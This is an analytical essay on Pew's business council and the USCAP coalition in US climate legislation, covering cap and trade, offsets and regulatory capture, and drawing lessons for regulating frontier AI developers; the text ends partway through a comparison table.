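# Foundation-backed business coalitions in climate policy and what they imply for engaging AI developers

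## What is a foundation-backed business coalition, and why would anyone fund one?

A foundation-backed business coalition is a group of companies that publicly supports government action on a problem, while charitable foundations pay for much of the related organising and expert work. Two well-known examples come from American climate policy. In 1998 the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, a nonprofit policy group, formed the Business Environmental Leadership Council, whose member companies endorsed climate action and advised the center. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), launched in January 2007, brought more than two dozen companies together with large environmental organisations to write a national emissions law and lobby Congress to pass it. In June 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill close to USCAP's design, the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman-Markey,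 by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on such a bill.

People who want binding rules for artificial intelligence face a similar choice of allies. Frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models) know things about the technology that legislators do not, and the industry lobbies heavily. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose 120% from 2022 to 2023, with industry hiring 85% of them. A foundation or a nonprofit could try to draw some of these companies into an alliance for regulation. The climate record bears on whether such an alliance would help to pass good rules or help the companies to weaken them.

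### Who pays, who convenes and who joins

A coalition's funder gives money, usually as grants to nonprofits. The convener recruits the members, runs the meetings and manages the drafts. A member company lends its name and its executives' time, and often pays a fee.

Foundations can therefore back a coalition without paying its companies. *Naming the Problem* (Skocpol 2013), a political scientist's post-mortem of the climate campaign, reports that USCAP's corporate and environmental members each paid dues of $100,000 a year and lent their chief executives to a long negotiation. Large foundation grants helped the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the Natural Resources Defense Council take part in the bargaining. One organisation can also hold different roles in different bodies. The Pew Center convened its own business council and then sat in USCAP as a member.

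A foundation might fund a business coalition to improve the odds of passing climate legislation. In August 2007 a group of environmental funders published a strategy, *Design to Win*, after consulting scientists, foundation staff and corporate consultants. *Design to Win* treated a cap on carbon output in the United States and the European Union as a pressing priority. It estimated that philanthropists were giving only about $200 million a year to the work that mattered most, and called for another $600 million annually. Even the larger sum would not go far if donors paid for emission cuts directly. A single statute can bind every power plant in the country, so spending money to help pass one looks like better value.

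The two climate bodies asked very different things of their members. A council that advises and endorses needs agreement on general principles, and a company can say that climate change calls for action without accepting any particular cost. A coalition that bargains over a bill has to agree on numbers, so USCAP's members had to settle targets and timetables for cutting greenhouse gases and how many pollution permits each industry would get. They published the result as a blueprint in January 2009. Such a blueprint commits everyone who signs it, including the environmental groups, and gives each company a say over provisions worth a great deal of money to it.

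### What there was to bargain over

Cap and trade is a legal limit on total emissions, divided into permits, or allowances, that companies can buy and sell. Each allowance covers one ton of greenhouse gas. The government lowers the cap over time, so allowances become scarcer and cutting emissions becomes more profitable.

Two invented firms, A and B, each emit 100 tons a year. The government caps their combined emissions at 160 tons and gives each firm 80 allowances. A can cut up to 40 tons at $10 a ton, while B's cuts cost $50 a ton. Without trading, each firm would have to cut 20 tons, which would cost A $200 and B $1,000. With trading, A cuts 40 tons for $400 and sells its 20 spare allowances to B at, say, $30 each. A receives $600 and has $200 left after paying for its cuts. B pays $600 and cuts nothing, which saves it $400 compared with not trading. Emissions are 160 tons either way,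 but the total cost of the cuts falls from $1,200 to $400.

Both firms got their allowances free. If the government had auctioned all 160 at $30 each, it would have collected $4,800, and the firms would have made the same cuts. In this simple case, auctioning the allowances changes who gets the $4,800 but doesn't affect emissions. Skocpol notes that many environmentalists came to prefer auctions, partly because the revenue could fund green energy or go back to the people and regions that higher energy prices would hit hardest.

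An offset is a credit for an emission cut made outside the cap, which a company can use in place of an allowance. Suppose B pays a landowner $5 a ton for 20 tons of credits from planting trees, and no longer needs A's spare allowances. A then has no buyer, so it cuts only 20 tons and emits 80, while B still emits 100, for a total of 180 tons. The trees make up for the 20 tons above the cap if they absorb carbon that would otherwise have stayed in the air. If the landowner was going to plant them anyway, the credits have allowed 20 tons of extra emissions without any additional cut elsewhere.

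Preemption is when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Groups of states had begun to design their own carbon caps, and a company that operates in many states may accept a federal rule more readily if it replaces all the state rules. Environmental groups that agree to preemption lose the state laws even if the federal law turns out to be weak.

In the Senate, a minority can block a bill by refusing to end debate (a filibuster), and it takes 60 of the 100 votes to stop them. In 2008 a cap-and-trade bill from Joe Lieberman and the Republican John Warner failed with 48 votes in favour and 36 against. Democrats from coal and oil states were always going to vote no, so the sponsors needed Republicans. That need was a large part of why companies were attractive as partners, because climate strategists believed that business had great sway with Republican legislators. Skocpol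 complains that they "simply assumed" this.

### Coalitions of former enemies

EDF's interest in working with companies predates all of these carbon bills. Its head, Fred Krupp, argued for it in a *Wall Street Journal* essay on 20 November 1986. In his telling, American environmentalism began with conserving wild places such as Yosemite, and a second stage in the 1960s and 1970s set out to regulate and punish polluters. He proposed a third stage that would protect the environment while also serving "growth, jobs, taxpayer and stockholder interests". HuffPost's *Thirty Years of Third-Stage Environmentalism*, an opinion piece critical of what followed, quotes his phrase "coalitions of former enemies" and his assurance that he was not rejecting the second stage. Krupp's essay still started an angry argument among environmentalists.

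Krupp soon got to try the idea out. Sulphur dioxide from Midwestern power plants was causing acid rain, which damaged lakes and forests in the Northeast, and President George H. W. Bush had promised to do something about it. Krupp joined Bush's White House and an electric company executive, Jim Rogers, in backing a system of tradable emission permits, and Congress wrote it into the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act. Emissions eventually fell far below the initial projections, and the cuts cost less than forecasters had expected. (Rogers later took part in USCAP as head of Duke Energy.)

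Funders understandably wanted to repeat that success, but it was a single case and probably an easier one. The acid-rain programme dealt with power plants, under a Republican president who wanted a bill, whereas a national carbon cap would raise the price of energy across the whole economy. The HuffPost piece argues that the 1990 success also did slower-acting harm, because it taught people to expect policies that benefit industry too, which let opponents dismiss any rule that simply costs companies money. That may be right, but the piece does not test it, and the Republican Party's turn against environmental regulation, which Skocpol documents at length, would produce much the same pattern.

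### Help, or capture?

Supporters of an alliance with business expect it to provide political support and technical expertise. If a large utility tells a senator that it can live with a carbon cap, the senator has less reason to fear for jobs at home and can cite the utility to voters who are worried about them. Companies also know what a given emissions cut would cost and which requirements would fail in practice. Wei and colleagues call some industry participation in policymaking both inevitable and desirable because of this expertise, which they think matters particularly in AI.

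Sceptics expect the companies to use their seats to bend the rules in their own favour. Companies can also hedge. Skocpol points out that USCAP's corporate members could negotiate the most favourable draft available while belonging to business associations that were likely to lobby against it. She regards this as normal conduct for people whose job is to maximise profit, which suggests that recruiting friendlier companies would not prevent it.

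The sceptics fear what is usually called regulatory capture. The idea owes most to the economist Stigler. His *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Stigler used this to explain why an industry with political power would seek rules instead of cash. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although he estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as well. But refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer to refining. He therefore hypothesised that any industry with enough political power will try to control the entry of rivals. For example, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

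Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article. They also think his language exaggerated the power of business, since companies often fight costly rules and lose. His evidence also had a gap. Stigler found that states with long rail hauls, where trucks competed less with railways, allowed heavier trucks, and he took this as a sign of railway influence. But long hauls also tend to occur in sparsely populated states, where heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so a legislature that cared only about the public might have set the same limits.

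In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly to deal with this sort of problem. An industry captures regulation when, by its own intent and action, it consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Profiting from a rule is not enough to prove capture. Anyone who alleges it has to say what the public interest is, in terms that others could show to be mistaken, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this, and that the industry's actions caused an appreciable part of the change. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture, which still leaves the public better off than it would be with no regulation, from strong capture, where the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or entirely replaced.

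Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture in AI as industry influence on policymakers that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest. Both the influence and the bad outcome are required, so influence that leads to a good policy is not capture. This definition covers firms that get weak rules, or none, as well as the case that much public discussion of AI still takes from Stigler, in which large firms seek strict rules to keep small ones out.

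The definition is hard to apply to a coalition, as the $4,800 example shows. If free allowances won over legislators without whom the cap would have failed, it is hard to say that they moved policy away from the public interest. If the cap would have passed with an auction, the firms took money that the public could have had, and this looks like weak capture (the public still gets its 160-ton limit). The answer depends on a guess about what else could have passed, so two people who agree on every line of a bill can disagree about whether it shows capture. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from the statutes that Congress has enacted. That standard works for an agency that drifts from its mandate, but not for companies that are helping to draft the statute.

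### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, another economist, went to work for the federal Council on Wage and Price Stability in 1976, reviewing proposed regulations. He found that some industry representatives were afraid he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules that applied to their companies. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this by analogy with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported such laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they shut down the competition for a day.

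Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), stated the theory more sharply, arguing that durable social regulation needs both groups. The moral case gives politicians a reason they can state in public, and the people who stand to profit spend some of their expected gains on politics. Those people care mostly about a rule's details. A bootlegger, for example, benefits from a ban on Sunday sales but not from a ban on Sunday drinking. Yandle's best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, whether or not they burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups celebrated. So did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the East, because the requirement removed much of the advantage their Western rivals had from selling cleaner coal.

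Yandle saw the same pattern in the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Limits on carbon hurt coal most and should win customers for natural gas. In 1998 Shell left the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that opposed the treaty, and the campaign group Friends of the Earth claimed credit. Yandle also cited a Shell chairman's remark that the company was promoting gas in countries with large coal reserves.

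A rule that benefits a company is not necessarily bad. A gas company can profit from a carbon cap that also cuts emissions, and that is not capture under the two-part definition. The theory does help identify provisions to check: exemptions for existing plants, rules that name a particular technology, and tougher standards for newcomers than for incumbents. It fits USCAP imperfectly because Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists could back the same law without ever meeting, whereas USCAP's members met and wrote the text together. This let the environmental groups see what each company was asking for and demand something in return, but it also meant that they endorsed the details.

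## How did the Pew Center's business council work, and what did it achieve?

Eileen Claussen had spent years regulating the kind of company she later recruited. From 1987 to 1993 she directed atmospheric programmes at the Environmental Protection Agency, where she developed the acid-rain programme, and she later became an assistant secretary of state. In 1998, soon after she resigned from that job, the Pew Charitable Trusts hired her as a consultant to work out what a new climate organisation might do. When she finished, Pew asked if she wanted to run it, she recalled in Katie Sosnowchik's *Eileen Claussen*, a 2001 magazine interview. The Pew Center opened in May 1998.

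Her first task there was to form the business council. She didn't believe anything would get done without some support from business. She started with "people that I regulated in my past life".

Pew was an unusual patron for this work. The children of Sun Oil's founder had set up the Pew trusts, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Global Warming Debate Cuts Two Ways*, and Sun, the company behind Sunoco petrol, was a member of the council by 2000. Pew funded a group that invited oil companies in, but it had also created the National Environmental Trust, an advocacy group that took a much harsher line on industry. In spring 1998 the National Environmental Trust leaked an oil-industry memo about a $5 million media plan, which included recruiting and training five scientists to speak to the press.

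### Who paid

Philanthropy Roundtable's *Pew Warms to Climate Change* puts Pew's launch money at $12 million, but doesn't cite a grant document or say how many years the money was meant to cover. The figures for the end of the relationship are firmer. In AFP's *US climate study group gets big oil funds* (2011), a spokesman put Pew's support at $3.5 million a year, almost 80% of the center's $4.4 million budget. Other foundations funded specific projects. The Doris Duke Foundation's *Pew Center on Global Climate Change* records a $395,000 grant in 2007 for briefing books explaining to Congress the design of a climate law, including cap and trade.

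The member companies appear to have paid the center nothing. Advertisements the center placed in newspapers and magazines in 2000 carried a notice that the companies did not contribute financially to it, and Claussen told Sosnowchik the same in 2001. But Carlisle (1999), in *White House Tries to Buy Support for Greenhouse Gas Reductions*, called the center "backed by Enron". Carlisle worked for a conservative think tank and gave no source. Enron belonged to the council by 2000, and he may have meant only that it was a member.

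The council's main rival, the anti-Kyoto Global Climate Coalition, set up by the National Association of Manufacturers in 1989, was instead funded by its members. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, examined its tax filings from 1994 onwards and found that all of its income came from members' dues, which ranged from $2,500 to $10,000 a company in 1994. If the $12 million figure is right, Pew committed more to its center at the outset than the $8.3 million the coalition reported spending in total. This comparison is a poor guide to the two sides' resources, however, because the coalition's members also ran their own campaigns. According to DeSmog's *Global Climate Coalition (GCC)*, the American Petroleum Institute paid a public relations firm $1.8 million in 1993 to generate letters and calls against a tax on fossil fuels.

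### What a company had to sign

Members signed the Pew Center on Global Climate Change's *Joint Statement of the Business Environmental Leadership Council*, which set out four beliefs. They accepted "the views of most scientists" that enough was known about climate change for them to act. They said businesses should take concrete steps, such as setting and meeting goals for their own emissions and investing in more efficient products. They called the Kyoto agreement a first step and said governments still had to put its market mechanisms into practice and involve the rest of the world more fully. They also believed that "reasonable policies, programs and transition strategies" could address climate change while the American economy kept growing.

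Claussen thought the clause on science was among the most important things she negotiated. It put the signatories at odds with the Global Climate Coalition, which still disputed the evidence. The week the council launched, the coalition's *Climate Watch* (1998) was promoting a petition whose signers saw "no convincing scientific evidence" that greenhouse gases would disrupt the climate.

The statement otherwise demanded little. It included no emissions figure or deadline, and it did not commit members to support a mandatory cap or to leave a trade association that opposed one. Seattle Weekly's *Green or greed?* (1998) reported that members had endorsed the Kyoto Protocol, but this overstates what they signed, which called the treaty a first step without asking the Senate to ratify it.

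Claussen expected more of members than the text required. She said in 2001 that they had to inventory their emissions, set targets and then make the cuts. By then, three years after the launch, only 16 of the 36 companies had set a target, and she said the others were at some stage of working on one. When the council had 37 members, she told the New Zealand journalist Brian Fallow that 20 had set targets.

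The entry terms eventually went beyond "reasonable policies". In 2009, Janet Peace of the Pew Center told a Canadian parliamentary committee (testimony on openparliament.ca) that members had to agree to four core principles, including mandatory climate legislation. But the council still had no agreed view of what the legislation should contain, and as Claussen had told Sosnowchik in 2001, "mandatory doesn't mean stringent".

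### Who joined

The council grew from 13 companies in May 1998 to 21 by January 2000, 36 by mid-2001 and 42 in July 2008, when Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Center on Global Climate Change Marks 10 Years* (2008) put the members' combined revenue at over $2 trillion. Peace counted 46 members in 2009, and there were 43 at the end of 2011 and 38 in 2021, so membership peaked at about the time of the 2009 House climate bill.

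The council's members included oil companies (BP, Shell and Sunoco), utilities (American Electric Power, Entergy and PG&E) and manufacturers (Boeing, DuPont, Toyota, Intel and Whirlpool). Some would pay heavily under a carbon cap, while others could expect to sell more of their efficient planes, cars or washing machines. They had no common interest in any particular bill, which is probably one reason the council kept to general principles.

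### Research, targets and meetings

The center commissioned its reports from outside experts, usually academics, and its staff spent a lot of time making them readable. The reports covered the effects of climate change, the economics of cutting emissions and policy design. The center had published 27 by mid-2001 and nearly 100 by 2008. Claussen said it distributed at least 4,000 copies of each.

Some reports dealt with questions in which members had a direct stake. One of the earliest, from October 1998, examined proposals to give companies credit for cutting emissions before any law made them do it. Suppose a government hands out allowances in proportion to each firm's recent emissions. A firm that has already cut will then get fewer than a rival that waited. Claussen took this worry seriously and listed it among her conditions for successful collaboration: companies that did good voluntarily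 should not be penalised once it became compulsory. (Three Environmental Defense Fund staff wrote a report on market mechanisms for the center that same month, so business was not the only interest with a hand in the research.)

The center also publicised its members' emission targets, which varied a good deal in how demanding they were. BP promised to bring its emissions 10% below their 1990 level by 2010 and set up a trading system among its own businesses to do it. *U.S. Business Strategies and Climate Change* (Levy, 2006) reports that BP announced in January 2003 that it had already made the cut and had saved $600 million in the process. Deere, which joined in 2008, aimed to reduce its emissions by 25% per dollar of revenue between 2005 and 2014. This is a much weaker promise, because if Deere's revenue grew by a third, it could hit the target without cutting its total emissions.

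Representatives of 18 to 20 companies met four times a year as a sort of executive committee. In mid-2001 Claussen held the whole council's first meeting on policy and politics, which 34 companies planned to attend. She apparently wanted her members to meet the opposition, and had invited White House officials, the new undersecretary of state and, for dinner, Senator Chuck Hagel, who had called the Kyoto Protocol "complete folly" three years before.

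The companies also had a say in the center's own positions. Peace told the Canadian committee that the center vetted all its policy recommendations with them to learn what would work in each industry, though the two sides did not always agree. This gave the center expertise it could not easily have got elsewhere. It also gave the companies a chance to soften recommendations before outsiders saw them, and outsiders could not tell how often this happened.

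### The claim that the center did not lobby

Claussen wrote in *Pew Center*, a September 1998 letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, that the center "does not do any lobbying". She presented it as a resource for journalists, policymakers and businesses.

This was probably accurate when she wrote it. Kelly Sims of Ozone Action, an environmental group, told Seattle Weekly that year that as far as she knew the members "haven't lobbied for or against anything". Her complaint was that nobody knew which policies they supported.

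By 2001 the center's staff had visited about 130 congressional offices in six months. Explaining the science or the policy options to a legislator need not count as lobbying in the legal sense, which generally involves taking a position on specific legislation. The center's later work is harder to reconcile with the letter. The center, called C2ES since 2011, says in its timeline that it worked with Senators John McCain and Joseph Lieberman in 2003 to produce the first bipartisan bill in Congress for a comprehensive, market-based climate policy. It also takes some credit for California's cap-and-trade programme of 2006, and in 2007 it helped to found USCAP, a coalition that lobbied openly.

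C2ES compiled this timeline for an anniversary, so it had good reason to make its role sound large. In 2008 the Pew Charitable Trusts described the center's work on the McCain-Lieberman bill more modestly, as meetings with officials and party leaders. Even so, helping senators produce a bill is lobbying in any ordinary sense of the word, so Claussen's description had stopped being true within about five years. I doubt it could have stayed true, since she wanted a law.

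The member companies had agreed to the council's principles, which did not oblige them to support the McCain-Lieberman bill. The center could promote a particular measure while a member stayed quiet about it or opposed it through another association.

### Did the council break up the Global Climate Coalition?

The coalition lost many of its best-known corporate members in the same years that the council grew. This could suggest that the council was taking members from the coalition, and edie's *The stage is set for US to resume leadership* comes close to saying so when it states that BP, Shell and DuPont left the coalition and "formed" the council.

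The dates give little evidence that the council drew companies out of the coalition, though. Brulle found that the coalition's membership peaked at 79 organisations in June 1991 and then ranged from 45 to 70. Climate Files, an archive of industry documents, dates the start of the large exodus of companies to 1996, two years before the council existed. BP's chief executive called for precautionary steps in 1997. Late that year the head of Sun wrote to President Clinton to praise his proposal to limit carbon emissions. Shell announced that it was leaving the coalition in April 1998, a month before the council's first advertisements. These companies had already changed their public positions when the council gave them a new group to join.

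The companies that left the coalition once the council was running provide a better test. Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, the utility Southern Company and General Motors all left between December 1999 and March 2000. Dunn reported soon afterwards in *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out* that none of the five had tried to join the Pew Center or a similar group. Ford still opposed ratification of the Kyoto Protocol, and a General Motors spokesman played down any change of policy. None of the five appears on the October 2006 membership list in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Pew Center Releases Comprehensive Guide to Developing Climate Change Related Business Strategies* either. They wanted to escape the coalition's reputation, and apparently they could do so without accepting the council's principles.

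The coalition's managers did not publicly blame the council. When Ford left the coalition, its director, Glenn Kelly, complained of "misinformation by fringe environmental groups", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Businesses take 'greener' stand on global warming*.

Levy, a management professor, makes a subtler case for the council's influence. He argues that new organisations such as the Pew Center undermined the coalition's claim to be the voice of industry on climate, and that the center gave its members a "vehicle for legitimizing the new position". This could matter even if no company moved directly from one group to the other. A car maker nervous about its reputation will find it easier to leave a lobby group when Boeing and DuPont have already publicly accepted the science. But Levy lists many other causes, including a backlash against the industry's attacks on climate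 science and the competitive shock of Toyota's hybrid car. He does not try to separate their effects, and doing so may be impossible. The council most likely recruited companies that were already leaving and made their departure more visible.

The coalition also lost less than its list of departures suggests. In March 2000 it restricted membership to trade associations (Global Climate Coalition, *GCC announces 2nd phase of strategic restructuring*, 2000), so a company could leave in its own name and still support a member association. Brulle notes that the American Petroleum Institute had represented all of the major oil companies in the coalition from the beginning. This made it easy for companies to hedge, and the council's statement did not forbid it.

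The Global Climate Coalition disbanded in 2002 with "its mission accomplished", according to Grist's *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*. Claussen had already said in mid-2001 that she did not see the Bush administration moving forward with Kyoto.

### Was it a cheap way to look green?

Critics on the left and right agreed that the companies were getting a good deal. Sims called the members' support for "some sort of action to do something" murky. Seattle Weekly suspected that Boeing regarded new rules on aircraft emissions as inevitable and wanted a say in how governments drafted them. Carlisle thought that every company endorsing emission cuts stood to profit from them. He pointed out that Toyota had its hybrid and Maytag had just developed an expensive washing machine that used less energy.

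Carlisle's argument proves less than he supposed, because companies can profit from good laws as well as bad ones. He also treats any product that might sell better as enough to explain a company's views, which makes his claim very hard to disprove. The complaint that companies gave little in return for membership is stronger. Members paid no dues, and in the early years they didn't need an emission target, yet they got regular access to senior officials and a place in national advertisements paid for with Pew's money.

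The public statement arguably had value even though it required little of members. Despite her doubts, Sims called it "a big step" for an industry group to say openly that the science justified precautionary action. Claussen argued that once the private sector had accepted the science, politicians who still questioned it looked rather silly. Some members, including BP, also did much more than the minimum. The light requirements probably explain why the council grew from 13 companies to 36 in three years. If Claussen had demanded support for a specific cap in 1998, only three or four companies might have joined.

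Companies were fairly open about also wanting influence over policy. For the guide that Pew announced in 2006, Andrew Hoffman of the University of Michigan surveyed 31 large companies, most of them probably council members. Hoffman reported that companies saw early action as a way to gain credibility and leverage over policy. Nearly all expected federal limits on greenhouse gases soon, and 84% of those thought the limits would take effect before 2015. A company with this motive can also want a good law, but it has much less reason to keep taking part if it stops believing that a law is coming.

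It's hard to find evidence that the council changed anything in Congress. In Pew's tenth-anniversary release, Senator Lieberman called the center's work "a major reason why the tide is turning" there, and the head of Entergy credited it with making business support for a mandatory policy normal. Both men were paying tribute to an ally, and Lieberman also predicted that strong legislation would pass soon. In a paper written before the shift Lieberman claimed, Levy found no effect of corporate climate efforts on total emissions. He studied business as a whole, so his finding doesn't rule out a useful contribution by the council.

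### After Pew stopped paying

On 9 November 2011 the Pew Center became the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, with Claussen still its president. The Pew Charitable Trusts had been changing from a private foundation into a public charity that ran its own programmes. A spokeswoman told AFP that its grants to the center had been due to end as part of this transition, which began in 2004.

Companies provided much of the replacement money. C2ES's *Center For Climate And Energy Solutions Launched In Washington, D.C* (2011) named Entergy, HP and Shell as "strategic partners" that had made substantial commitments over several years. The other major contributors were GE, Duke Energy, Bank of America, the Alcoa Foundation, the Energy Foundation and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund. GE soon became a fourth strategic partner. C2ES did not publish the amounts in these announcements, so they don't show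 what share of the budget came from business.

All of the corporate donors had been on the council's membership list in 2006: Entergy, HP, Shell, GE, Duke Energy, Bank of America and Alcoa. When C2ES announced GE's gift, it mentioned that Claussen sat on an advisory board for the company's environmental products programme.

SourceWatch's *Center for Climate and Energy Solutions* quotes the liberal website Think Progress calling the new body an "explicitly corporate-managed organization". The donor list shows only that companies funded C2ES, and C2ES stated that it kept "full and independent control" of its policies and publications. Its later positions were not obviously weaker, either. Its 2019 agenda for making the United States carbon neutral by 2050 is far more specific than anything in the 1998 statement, but by then many large companies were comfortable with such goals. Better evidence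 of independence would be a case where C2ES took a position that Shell or Duke opposed and lost their funding for it.

The center could certainly no longer give the simple assurance that Claussen gave in 2001, when she told Sosnowchik that it took no money from members and that this created "a different dynamic". She also said that Australians who wanted a Pew Center of their own could not see how to fund one without charitable foundations. Pew still supplied almost 80% of the center's budget when it left, seven years after its transition began, and the companies that the center convened were the obvious ones to ask for money.

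## How did USCAP turn business support into a draft law?

USCAP grew out of private talks that began in January 2006. General Electric, the Pew Center, the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) and the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group, set out to write a joint plan for federal limits on greenhouse gases. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) joined them, and the Pew Center then recruited companies from its business council, including Alcoa, BP, Caterpillar, Duke Energy and DuPont. The council's members had never agreed on a particular law, but after eight years of meetings the center presumably knew which of them might be willing to negotiate one.

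The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit that mediates policy disputes, ran the talks, and the participants kept them secret throughout 2006. Secrecy let a company propose a concession without its trade association knowing. It also kept out people the result would affect. The founders included no coal-mining company, trade union or consumer group, and outsiders who disliked the basic design could not object until the members had committed to it.

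USCAP launched publicly on 22 January 2007, and its members were ten companies and the four nonprofits from the private talks. Four of the companies sold electricity (Duke Energy, PG&E, PNM Resources and FPL Group). The others were General Electric, BP America, DuPont, Alcoa, Caterpillar and the investment bank Lehman Brothers. NRDC's launch release, *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* (2007), put the companies' combined market value at more than $750 billion.

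In a short document, *A Call for Action*, the members asked Congress for mandatory emission cuts, with cap and trade as the cornerstone. This went well beyond the Pew Center's 1998 joint statement, which did not commit companies to any mandatory limit. The members also agreed on six principles for a climate law: it should account for the global nature of the problem, recognise the importance of technology, be environmentally effective, create economic opportunity, be fair to the sectors it hit hardest, and reward companies that had acted early. They did not yet have to say how much fairness to a coal-burning utility would cost or who would pay for it.

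### The price of a seat

If all 31 member organisations in January 2009 paid their full annual dues of $100,000, the coalition collected $3.1 million a year. The fee was trivial for General Electric, and the time its chief executive had to spend on the negotiations was probably the more serious commitment. A nonprofit had to pay the same $100,000, as well as the economists, lawyers and lobbyists it needed to argue with a large utility about the details.

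Foundations paid for much of this work at EDF and NRDC. Skocpol writes that the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations led the push for environmental groups to make climate change a priority, and that the Energy Foundation and the Sea Change Foundation also put money into cap-and-trade policy. She does not link particular grants to USCAP, so it's unclear how much each funder contributed to the negotiations.

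After *Design to Win* appeared, major foundations committed more than $1.1 billion over five years to ClimateWorks, a new foundation that opened in 2008. This is the largest sum in her account, but only part of it could have gone to an American cap, because ClimateWorks was set up to fight climate change in many countries and by many means. Hewlett had also laid groundwork for a cap earlier by supporting a bipartisan commission of experts that recommended a national cap-and-trade system in 2004.

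### A bigger coalition, and one departure

USCAP doubled in size in May 2007. Environmental Defense, as EDF was then called, announced in *U.S. Climate Action Partnership Doubles, More CEOs Call for Cap on Carbon* (2007) that twelve more companies had joined, including Shell, ConocoPhillips, Dow, Deere, PepsiCo and General Motors, the first car maker to do so. The Nature Conservancy and the National Wildlife Federation also joined. Ford and Chrysler followed that summer.

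EDF described the coalition's goal at this point as a 60 to 80% cut in emissions from current levels by 2050. That is a wide range, since a 60% cut leaves twice as many emissions as an 80% cut.

The new members made the coalition more impressive but complicated the bargaining. Oil refiners, car makers and power companies now had to agree on questions such as who would be responsible for the carbon in petrol. They decided that fuel suppliers should hand in allowances for the fuel drivers burned, because regulating every driver was impractical. In their published text, they called this "a critically important accounting function" and asked Congress to make sure that drivers could see the carbon price in what they paid. An oil company seems to have insisted on this wording.

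The coalition presented its plan to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 15 January 2009. Petroleum Economist's *US* (2009) counted 26 companies and five environmental groups behind it. A sixth group, the National Wildlife Federation, was missing. Skocpol dates its exit to early 2009 but doesn't explain it. The timing suggests that the federation would not endorse the finished text and could avoid doing so only by leaving.

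### What the members agreed

The U.S. Climate Action Partnership set out its plan in *A Blueprint for Legislative Action* (2009). It made detailed recommendations, but Congress still had to write the bill. The members called the blueprint a consensus product, acknowledged that they did not include every stakeholder, and said other paths were possible.

USCAP's members disagreed about the target for 2020, so they proposed a range of 80% to 86% of 2005 emissions. According to a footnote, each member would lobby for its own preferred number within that range. The two ends differ by around 365 million tons a year when applied to the emissions that the House bill later covered. For 2050, the members agreed on 20% of 2005 emissions, which was close to the strict end of the range that EDF had given in 2007.

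The companies accepted strict targets in return for generous limits on offsets. The members stated this trade openly in the Blueprint. They considered the targets affordable provided that Congress adopted the offsets and other measures to contain costs, and said that with fewer offsets, only weaker targets would keep costs the same. This gave every signatory a reason to defend provisions it might otherwise have opposed. An environmental group that attacked the offsets, for instance, would have invited the companies to reopen the targets.

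The coal terms worked in much the same way, but with explicit conditions. The members wanted new coal plants to emit no more than 1,100 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour if permitted after the start of 2015, and no more than 800 pounds if permitted after the start of 2020. The first limit is roughly half of what a conventional coal plant emits, so a new plant would have to capture carbon and store it underground. But the limits would apply only if Congress adopted a programme to pay cash for stored carbon and regulators finished the rules for pipelines and storage sites. If either condition was unmet at the start of 2012, the first limit would not take effect until three years after both were met.

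The members put the extra cost of the first few capture projects at $90 a ton. They expected carbon prices to be too low to cover such costs until about 2025, and proposed that the government pay the difference for each plant's first ten years. At $90 a ton, storing 5 million tons a year would cost the public $450 million annually. Supporters could defend this as the price of developing a technology the country would need, but it was also a large subsidy for companies that burned coal.

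Several provisions treated new plants more strictly than old ones. New coal plants could not receive free allowances of their own, and new industrial sites would fall under the cap once they emitted 10,000 tons a year, compared with 25,000 for existing sites. Stigler and Yandle would have expected incumbents to ask for rules like these. Environmental groups also had reason to want them, because a coal plant can run for decades and changing its design is cheaper before it is built. Both motives probably mattered, but the text alone can't show which mattered more.

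The members also turned the principle of rewarding early action into a specific proposal. They asked for a reserve of allowances for companies that had cut their emissions before the law took effect, possibly as far back as 1995. Claussen had wanted this protection for the business council's members.

### The Blueprint and the House bill

The House Energy and Commerce Committee released a discussion draft on 31 March 2009 (EPA, 2009), less than eleven weeks after USCAP presented its plan there. Representatives Henry Waxman and Edward Markey introduced the bill on 15 May, and the committee approved it on 21 May.

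The similarities between the two texts are strong evidence that USCAP influenced the bill, but they don't prove it supplied every shared idea. Democratic staff of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce noted in *Full Committee Business Meeting on May 18* (2009) that the committee had held dozens of hearings on energy and climate in the previous two and a half years. Senators had also written several cap-and-trade bills by then.

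The targets in the table come from *Greenhouse Gas Legislation* (Holt and Whitney, 2009), an analysis by Congress's research staff of the bill as it passed the House. The figures for offsets and free allowances come from *H.R. 2454 American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009* (Congressional Budget Office, 2009), which examined the version that left the committee. The House amended the bill before voting, though apparently without changing its overall scale very much. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that the committee's version would raise $846 billion over ten years and that the final version would raise $873 billion (Congressional Budget Office, 2009).

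| | USCAP Blueprint | House climate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Cap in 2012, as a share of 2005 emissions | 97–102% | About 97% |
| Cap in 2020 | 80–86% | 83% |
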